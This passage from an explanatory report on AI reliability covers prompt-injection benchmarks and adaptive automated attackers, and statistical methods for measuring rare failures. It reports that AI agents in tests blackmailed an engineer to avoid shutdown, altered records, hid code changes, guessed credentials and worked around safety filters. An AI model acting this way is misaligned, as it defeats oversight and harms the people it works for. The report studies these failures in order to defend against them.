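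Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of attacks from its competitions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. In Anthropic's later results, which add nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate for Opus 5 is 4.8 percent. Anthropic also changed which safeguards were active, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. Fable 5.1 did best, at 1.0 percent. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2 percent, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent.

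Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It also reports tests of coding agents against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from experience. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. "Detectors" are programs that check incoming material for injected instructions.

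| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31 of 40) | 56.9% (38 of 40) | 12.8% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% (27 of 40) | 90.9% (40 of 40) | 18.2% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.5% (36 of 40) | 15.8% (35 of 40) |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but less safe against the stronger one. Detectors cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 by 80 percent, but Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The tests were harsh because Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios. A real attacker seldom knows the target so well, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

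A separate filter, meant to prevent misuse for hacking, redirected about 64 percent of requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker's successful attacks on Fable 5.1 all went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter may have left Fable 5.1 with the easier cases, but the result suggests that a safeguard against one danger can increase exposure to another.

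According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's own automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios in a copy of the competition, compared with 13 percent for human testers. OpenAI then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's "direct" injections, one of the classes of attack that OpenAI tests. That is a large improvement, but it was measured against an attacker whose methods the model had been trained on. The results for Opus 5 show that a model can do much worse when the attacker improves.

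Later models have continued to improve on their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports progress in the cheaper Haiku 5.5 too. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than the other models Anthropic tested, so resisting instructions injected by third parties doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse a harmful user.

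### Effects on products

Agents that browse the web have reached the market despite prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledges in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the agent in its Atlas browser becomes a more valuable target as it does more for users. The company responded by searching for attacks automatically and patching the weaknesses it found. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted the same month that the problem may never be fully solved.

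Anthropic sells Claude Cowork, an agent that can use a browser, with detectors that are always on. In its strongest safeguard setting, which also blocks dangerous actions, none of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. However, the attackers had developed them against an older model and had not adapted them to the safeguards. Anthropic does restrict direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, but its reason is that people might misuse the model in biology or cybersecurity.

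Detectors also raise false alarms. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested 16 models on pairs of web pages that were identical except that one contained an injection. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall detection score but wrongly flagged about 14 to 15 percent of the harmless pages. If one page in 1,000 contained an attack, an agent that read 10,000 pages would get about 1,400 false alarms and at most ten real ones. A small detector that the researchers trained for this task wrongly flagged 1.35 percent of harmless pages when it read their HTML code, so it would raise about 135 false alarms over the same 10,000 pages.

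A model that can recognize an attack may also fail to resist it. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction, the same model flagged the page as an attack when the researchers asked about it separately.

### Is an attack a distribution shift?

Under the definition used so far, an attack is a distribution shift whenever the inputs in use differ from those in testing. But an attacker looks for inputs the model handles badly and changes approach after each repair, while the deployment distribution Q normally doesn't depend on the model's weaknesses. For example, customers don't start writing "end my plan" because an assistant handles it badly.

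The two cases need different measures. If a(x) is again the probability of handling input x correctly, and S is the set of inputs an attacker can produce, then:

average failure = Σ Q(x) [1 − a(x)]

worst-case failure = the largest value of 1 − a(x) for any x in S

Suppose an agent always mishandles one of 10,000 possible messages and handles the rest correctly. If all the messages are equally likely, it fails 0.01 percent of the time, which is below the break-even error rate for many jobs, but an attacker who finds the bad message can make it fail every time by sending that message.

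Chen and colleagues measured something close to both. Most of their injections came from live websites, so they are examples of what agents already encounter. The researchers first tried each injection unchanged, then let an automated attacker revise it, with up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. The table gives results for four of the seven agents.

| Model used as agent | Original injection succeeds | Success after revision |
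|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 did best against the original injections, but Sonnet 5 did much better against the revised ones. Repetition alone doesn't explain the rise in successful attacks on GPT-5.5, since 64 independent attempts at the original success rate would include at least one success only 27 percent of the time. Attacks succeeded more often when they only had to change the agent's answer than when they had to change something outside it, such as a file or message. Against Sonnet 5, the first kind succeeded 41 percent of the time and the second kind 8 percent.

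The original injections are therefore a reasonable guide to crude attacks that reach many people, but a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do to a bank's agent. The study doesn't show how often agents meet either kind of attack, because it started with pages that filters had already marked as suspicious.

Accidental shifts and deliberate attacks also call for different defenses. Developers can address accidental shifts by collecting unfamiliar inputs from real use and fixing the most harmful failures first. This helps less against an attacker who can switch to another weakness. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, a US government center that tests AI systems, argues that security tests have to keep changing as attackers adapt. Companies can also restrict an agent's permissions so a successful attack does less damage.

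Attacks and accidental shifts should count as separate constraints on deployment, even though both are forms of distribution shift. An agent that handles every dialect and typing error might still follow instructions in a stranger's email, and training it on more dialects would not make it safe to use. Average accuracy matters even less here, since an agent can summarize every ordinary inbox correctly and still be easy to hijack.

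### Does safety training carry over to new situations?

Developers also train models to behave well when nobody is attacking them, but that training may not cover every situation the models meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 4 models, acting as agents in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without software tools. The researchers concluded that this training had not taught the models how to behave as agents, so the models fell back on patterns from the text they first learned from, such as science fiction.

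Researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each misbehaved in tests involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much text | About 1% |
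| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | About 1% |

The last method used only 3 million tokens of text, compared with about 85 million for the method above it. Its text was also less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The results depended heavily on the quality of that advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent.

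Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehavior on the tests but not in a broader automated audit, where the version trained on advice did best. Training on cases similar to the tests can therefore make misbehavior harder to detect without removing it. Anthropic had used such training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from its training, that model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, although the two models also differ in other ways.

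Some training material unlike the tests also helped. Documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment. In another, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of unused tools to chat training brought a small further gain.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results for training on documents that describe aligned or misaligned AIs. The misaligned documents had effects mainly in situations similar to those in the documents, and these effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, the kind of document used in training made little difference.

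OpenAI's result suggests that the benefit depends on details nobody fully understands. It doesn't refute Anthropic's result, because OpenAI used different documents and a different model. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't explain several of their results, and they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models.

The same examples of good behavior can fit several different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. Examples of good behavior in training therefore don't determine what a model will do when those values conflict.

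Unwanted behavior can also carry over to new tasks. While training Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer tasks had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and related cheating then appeared in tasks outside that training.

New problems have still turned up after models improved on known tests. After progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records and hiding changes to code. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best scores so far on Anthropic's audit of thousands of simulated situations, but *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) acknowledges that the audit still has limits.

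Misbehavior in actual use appears rare. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses it examined. But outside testers, rather than Anthropic's own evaluations, caught an incident in which the model read files outside its test environment.

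## Can rare failures be measured before release?

To estimate how often its model bypassed controls, Anthropic monitored staff who were already using the model. Before a product has users, its developers have to rely on tests, and small tests usually miss rare failures.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a model completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, U, is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

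(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The table shows how many clean trials this formula requires. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the figure for 99.9 percent as an example for software that reads financial documents.

| Accuracy to demonstrate | Failure rate must be below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 |
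| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Drug companies use the same rule when a trial records no cases of a side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The rule gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, so it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

Models that meet the limit can also fail this test. A model with one-tenth of the allowed failure rate still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once during the required trials. If it does fail, the developers need a longer test to show that it meets the limit.

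Measuring a rare failure rate precisely takes far more runs than showing that it is below a limit. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one-tenth of that rate would take about 10 million runs.

The number of trials needed also depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator would need at least 915 clean trials for a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. According to the paper, the smaller test is well within current practice and the larger one is beyond it.

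### What a clean test leaves open

The 3/n bound applies only to the distribution the trials came from. If no input is more than r times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in the test, and the bound becomes 3r/n. In the subscription example, "end my plan" made up one in ten cancellation requests in the test and four in ten in use, so r is 4 and the developers would need four times as many clean trials to get the same bound.

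More trials don't help with inputs that the test leaves out. Suppose a model completes 300,000 trials without a failure, which seems to limit its failure rate to about 0.001 percent. If 0.1 percent of real requests are of a kind that never appears in the test, the model might fail every one of them, and its failure rate in use could be about 0.101 percent, or about 100 times that limit.

The trials must also be independent. Running 3,000 prompts 100 times each produces 300,000 results, but these provide little more evidence than 3,000 trials if the model's failures are mostly repeatable, as GPT-6.2 Astra's were on simple questions. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 0.1 percent instead of 0.001 percent.

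### Searching for failures

Kim and colleagues reduced the number of runs by looking for inputs that were likely to cause failures. They used nine templates for school mathematics problems and created about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers. They tested three small models, had each one answer a problem several times, and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong.

The failures clustered around a few values. In one template, a juggler has a number of balls, some of them golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used little reasoning, 82 percent of its failures on this template came from versions where that fraction was 2/7. In one, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Since 2/7 was one of 31 possible fractions, versions containing it failed roughly 140 times as often as the others.

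A uniform sample would therefore spend about 97 percent of its runs on versions that rarely fail. The researchers instead used a search procedure called the cross-entropy method. It starts with a uniform sample, then makes the values found in failed versions more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, the researchers mixed the resulting distribution with the original one so that every version could still appear.

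This sample contains too many failures, so the researchers corrected for the change with importance sampling:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ f(zᵢ) P(zᵢ) / G(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the i-th of N sampled versions, and f(zᵢ) is 1 if the model fails it and 0 otherwise. P is the original distribution and G is the one the search produces. Suppose the search makes 2/7 appear in half the sample instead of one version in 31. Each failure on 2/7 then counts as 2/31 of a failure. If 10,000 runs produced 100 failures, all involving 2/7, the estimated failure rate would be 0.065 percent, compared with an unweighted rate of 1 percent.

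The formula works only if G can produce every version that might fail. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that estimates become unstable when G gives too little probability to an important kind of failure. Most samples then miss that failure, which makes the estimate too low. Occasionally a sample includes it with a very large weight, which makes the estimate far too high.

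In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template and a majority vote over 16 answers, the search needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. With four answers per vote, the same model and template showed almost no gain. No other combination of model and template gained more than about 17-fold. Voting removes many random errors and leaves the repeatable ones, which are easier to find. A product that gives a single answer would still make the random errors.

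The lowest failure rate the study measured was 0.017 percent, which corresponds to between three and four nines of accuracy, although its title refers to five nines (99.999 percent).

For some templates, the researchers found no failures and reported an upper bound of 0.00053 percent on the failure rate, which would meet the five-nines standard. But that bound is valid only for a million independent trials, and the trials reused stored answers to about 100,000 versions. Counting each version once raises the bound tenfold, too high to meet the standard.

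The method is most useful when developers can list the possible inputs and check the answers automatically. Both are easy with school mathematics templates, but nobody can list in advance the requests a general-purpose assistant will receive. The tests also don't show whether failures in the largest models are concentrated enough for the search to save much work.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

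A model can also fail only rarely on a fixed prompt, because it chooses its words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five small open-weight models with 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it instead chose words randomly and answered each request 10,000 times, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

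To avoid so many runs, the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then used importance sampling to correct for the adjustment. This took 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling and produced matching estimates. The method requires access to the model's weights and another model to recognize harmful answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that samples only from the original model and devotes more runs to partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

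Even an accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to other wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewording. The typical effect is smaller, since 19 percent is the highest of 25 results, but testing only the original wording would have missed the problem.

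### Forecasting from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that a small test would probably miss. For each prompt, they estimated the probability that the model would show an unwanted behavior. They then used extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set of prompts.

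They converted each probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

If the theory holds for these prompts, the highest score in a set rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the small test and extended it.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of causing the behavior, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

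Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method mainly on Claude models from 2024, including on whether the models would reveal dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the results for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader set of tests that forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt, 72 percent were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

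A tenfold error in a forecast failure rate may be acceptable when deciding which risks to investigate, but it is too large for deciding whether a model meets a strict limit. If the forecast is 1 failure in 100,000 and the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a company with a limit of 1 in 50,000 would release the model by mistake.

These forecasts also depend on later prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts, and the researchers say they did not study distribution shift. Angell and colleagues used extreme-value theory to predict risks on rewordings they had held back. But they divided the rewordings at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same requests. Predicting risks on those rewordings is much easier than predicting what a new group of users will ask.

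### When the answer key is wrong

If the answer key to a 300,000-question test is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, a perfect model will appear to fail 300 times.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. In one question, someone has 14 bags of cookies and the task is to find how many bags they have, but the listed answer is 2. Another mentions ten cattle stalls at first and twenty later.

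The table shows how many apparent model errors came from faulty questions or answers.

| Benchmark | Share of apparent errors caused by the benchmark |
|---|---|
| SVAMP, simple arithmetic problems | About 75% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 48% |
| Winograd WSC, working out what a pronoun refers to | 10% |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 5% |

Faulty questions can also hide real failures, because researchers may assume that the last few percent of errors on a saturated benchmark are all mistakes in the answer key. After the cleanup, Vendrow and colleagues found repeatable failures that had gone unnoticed. Three models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85 percent of the time. A 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes added one to the result of an exact division. In one example, it correctly calculated that a school needed 737 buses, then answered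 738. When the right answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20 percent of the time.

These models are from January 2025 or earlier, so the failures may no longer occur. The checks could also miss a faulty question if its answer key was wrong and every model's answer matched it.

Calculating answers with a formula, as Kim and colleagues did, prevents many such mistakes but doesn't guarantee a clear question. One of their templates gives a ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, then a single total that adds the teaspoons and cups together. Qwen2.5-Math 7B often tried to convert the cups to teaspoons, and 86 percent of its failures on the template came from versions in which the water part of the ratio was 1. The strange wording may have caused some of these failures.

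If the checker misses failures, the test makes the model look safer than it is. A checker that detects only half of all failures doubles the number of clean trials needed, because the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 6/n.

### Reliability for a particular user

Xingyu Zhao argues that a reliability claim must specify a group of users and an operational profile, which describes what those users will send and how often. The claim must also state what counts as a failure and which version of the service it covers. A new model, system prompt or search tool may make the old evidence irrelevant.

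Developers should choose difficult and unusual cases when looking for faults, but to estimate reliability they should sample cases in proportion to how often users will encounter them, or reweight the results to correct for the difference.

Research on IBM software illustrates why the number of faults is a poor measure of reliability. About a third of the faults observed in nine large products each caused a failure once every 5,000 years of use, on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, or ten times as many.

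Importance sampling can use failures on test cases to estimate how often a model will fail for its users. If G is the distribution of test cases and Q is the distribution of users' requests, each failure on a test case z is weighted by Q(z)/G(z). The same test results can be reweighted for different groups of users. But Zhao notes that reweighting "cannot replace observations from excluded regions".

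Testers of Zhao's hypothetical billing assistant estimate that 1.8 percent of conversations end in a serious failure, with a 95 percent upper bound of 2.9 percent. The company should not accept the assistant yet because the upper bound exceeds the 2.5 percent limit, even though the estimate is below it. Roughly 12 failures in 670 independent conversations would give these figures. If the true rate is 1.8 percent, a test of about 1,300 conversations would have an even chance of showing that the assistant meets the limit.

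For a limit like this, finding enough conversations may be easier than knowing whether they are representative. Suppose an assistant fails on 0.01 percent of routine requests and 1 percent of difficult ones. If difficult requests make up 1 percent of use, its overall failure rate is about 0.02 percent. If they make up 5 percent, it is about 0.06 percent. A company that knows only that the share is between 1 and 5 percent should use the higher failure rate.

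Zhao presents this approach as a research agenda and has not tested it as a whole. Privacy rules may prevent companies from recording the requests they need, and small groups of users may provide too little data. In some cases, the evidence may not support the claim.

### Replaying real conversations

AI companies with many existing users can approximate an operational profile from past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes the old model's last response from a conversation and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI then counts unwanted behaviors, such as lying about tool use.

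Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded predictions of how often 20 kinds of behavior would occur. It also tested its prediction method on earlier releases, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might produce an estimate of 15 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly tenfold.

OpenAI separated errors caused by changes in users' prompts from those caused by an unrealistic simulation, for example because search results had changed since the original conversation. The unrealistic simulation seemed to be the larger source, especially for the biggest errors. This fits Seegmiller and Preum's finding that the passage of time had little effect, though new users and places had much larger ones.

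The method can't measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and past conversations can't show how people will use a feature that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post that outside testers seldom have access to private conversations. When OpenAI used the public WildChat collection instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Public data can therefore support a rough estimate, but it can't prove that a model meets a strict limit.

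### Weak robustness or a lack of proof?

Many current agents fail too often to work alone, and better testing would not change that. The most accurate agent in the Princeton study failed about 20 percent of tasks, and a test of 100 tasks is enough to show that such an agent falls far short of 99 percent reliability.

When a model rarely fails, the binding constraint can instead be a lack of evidence that it is reliable enough. Suppose a model fails once in a million real requests and the company allows one failure in 100,000. The model is already good enough, so improving it would do little to help the company approve it. Testing it on 300,000 representative requests probably would help, since the model would have a 74 percent chance of passing without a failure.

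The cost of that evidence depends on how the answers are checked. If each trial costs 10 cents and a program can check the result, 300,000 trials cost $30,000. If a lawyer has to check each answer, and each check takes $50 worth of time, the checking alone costs $15 million. A company could afford to show that a model extracts invoice totals reliably but not that it gives reliable legal advice, even if the model were equally good at both.

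Weak robustness also makes reliability harder to prove. Zhao gives the example of a calculator designed to ignore spaces. Its developers don't have to test "17+25" with every arrangement of spaces, because the design guarantees the same answer. Language models have no comparable guarantee that two wordings of a request will produce equally good answers. Developers therefore need evidence about the wordings their users will choose, which they may not have for a new product.

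## Can deployment go ahead without fixing the rare failures?

A company deploys a model as part of a system of software, rules and people, and that system can be dependable even if the model isn't. If the model fails on 1 percent of requests and safeguards stop 90 percent of those failures, customers see a failure rate of 0.1 percent. For a job that tolerates that rate, weak robustness would no longer prevent deployment. But this only works if the safeguards still function on the unfamiliar inputs that make the model fail.

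### Abstaining when confidence is low

A system can be designed to answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise to abstain by declining the request or passing it to a person. Its coverage is the share of requests it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A higher threshold lowers coverage, but it also lowers selective risk if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

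The earlier model with persistent tail errors gets 30 percent of tail requests wrong and 0.1 percent of all others. Tail requests make up 2 percent of the total.

| Requests the system passes to a person | Coverage | Error among its answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.70% |
| Every tail request | 98% | 0.10% |
| Half of the tail requests | 99% | 0.40% |
| A random 2% of all requests | 98% | 0.70% |

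Passing on every tail request removes most of the errors with little downside. The benefit comes entirely from picking the right requests, because passing on the same number at random removes none.

The right threshold depends on what errors cost. In the earlier job, where a success earns $5 and a failure costs $5,000, answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds 99.9 percent. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes one way to choose a threshold. Developers take questions with known answers, calculate an upper bound on selective risk at each threshold, and pick the most permissive threshold whose bound meets their target. However, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that distribution shift voids this kind of guarantee.

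### Does confidence still work on unfamiliar inputs?

AUROC is a common measure of how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared standard medical exam questions with specialist ones. Confidence scores for Qwen2.5 32B came from the probabilities it gave each option, while the newer models were asked to rate their own certainty.

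| Model | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, specialist | AUROC, standard | AUROC, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72% | 15% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 95% | 58% | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95% | 45% | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96% | 41% | 0.54 | 0.41 |

Confidence was close to useless on the specialist questions for most models, including some that answered over 90 percent of the standard ones correctly. Looking up medical documents raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on specialist questions from 14.8 to 26.0 percent, but its confidence didn't indicate which questions needed a lookup. The specialist questions were much harder and had ten options instead of four, so the results are better evidence about difficulty than about unusual wording.

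A threshold can also fail even when confidence still ranks answers fairly well. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate component to judge which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. They set its thresholds on trivia questions from TriviaQA, then applied them unchanged to other factual questions from NQ-Open. AUROC, which measures how well scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, fell only from 0.85 to 0.79, but the error rate among released answers rose from 14.5 to 43.0 percent. With a simpler filter based on the model's own confidence, the error rate rose from 23.0 to 63.6 percent.

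Those absolute error rates are overstated because the automatic grading rejected some valid answers. The model was also much less accurate on NQ-Open to begin with. Still, under the study's scoring rule, which penalized errors, both systems did worse on NQ-Open than a system that never answered. To reset the thresholds, someone would have to notice that the setting had changed and get graded answers from it.

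Developers can, however, train models to give more reliable confidence estimates on unfamiliar kinds of questions. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a component that learned to estimate confidence on mathematics problems also worked well on factual questions. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that similar training on mathematics improved confidence estimates on science and trivia questions, although it treats one set of factual questions as a more extreme shift. These studies don't show that confidence estimates can support a threshold as strict as 99.9 percent.

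Agreement between repeated answers is another common sign of confidence. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues that drew 15 answers to each question. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between runs, but only 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors that the model repeated every time.

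### Voting over repeated runs

Voting has the same weakness. Running the model several times and returning the most common answer removes random errors but keeps repeatable ones. The table compares two assistants that are each right 90 percent of the time, assuming independent runs and only two possible answers.

| Assistant | One run | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on every request | 90% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
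| Always right on nine requests in ten, always wrong on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Voting can even lower accuracy. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time on a question with two possible answers, the majority answer from 25 runs is right about 15 percent of the time. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting lowered accuracy on 57 percent of a set of hard science questions for one small model and on 66 percent for another.

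A right answer that appears in a minority of runs can still win a vote across runs if the wrong answers differ from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30 percent of the time. But Althoubi found that wrong answers agree more often when models reason before answering. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 30 to 49 percent with reasoning switched on. Reasoning also left fewer wrong answers to correct. Voting over eight runs removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

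Polling different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions.

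Rewording a request can help more than repeating it. If a model always fails on one wording but handles most others, taking the majority answer across several wordings can correct the failure. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, this method recovered most of the performance GPT-4.1 had lost on reworded mathematics problems. An agent has to take the vote before it acts, because repeating an action such as a refund would issue the refund again each time.

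### Checking the output automatically

Some checks need no language model. A program can reject a refund larger than the original payment, or run tests on new code. These checks work on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, but they only cover mistakes that someone anticipated. For example, the refund check would allow a refund of the original payment to a customer who wasn't entitled to one.

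Developers also use language models as checkers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the study doesn't measure how much time people would spend checking correct passages that a system flagged.

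*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same blind spot in checks of AI-written clinical notes. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and adding more votes, and none made the checks good enough to use. This is serious in medicine, where a note that leaves out an allergy can look complete.

Adding checkers helps less when they tend to miss the same failures. If two checkers each missed 30 percent of failures, 9 percent would get past both if their misses were independent, but 30 percent would if their misses were identical. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges whose shared errors made them worth only about two independent votes.

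### How much human review does a target require?

Human review can catch errors that software misses, but it takes time. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review 16 AI systems would need on 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the system reads a patient's records, decides whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and rates its confidence. A clinician reviews any case below a chosen confidence threshold.

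The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

reliability = coverage × accuracy on accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' accuracy

The researchers chose each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. They required 95 percent confidence that overall reliability was at least 76 percent.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
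| AUROC of its confidence | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy on its most confident half | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Cases needing review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would be enough | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two systems were 0.3 points apart in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews per 10,000 cases because its confidence predicted its mistakes less reliably. A company that looked only at average accuracy would miss this difference.

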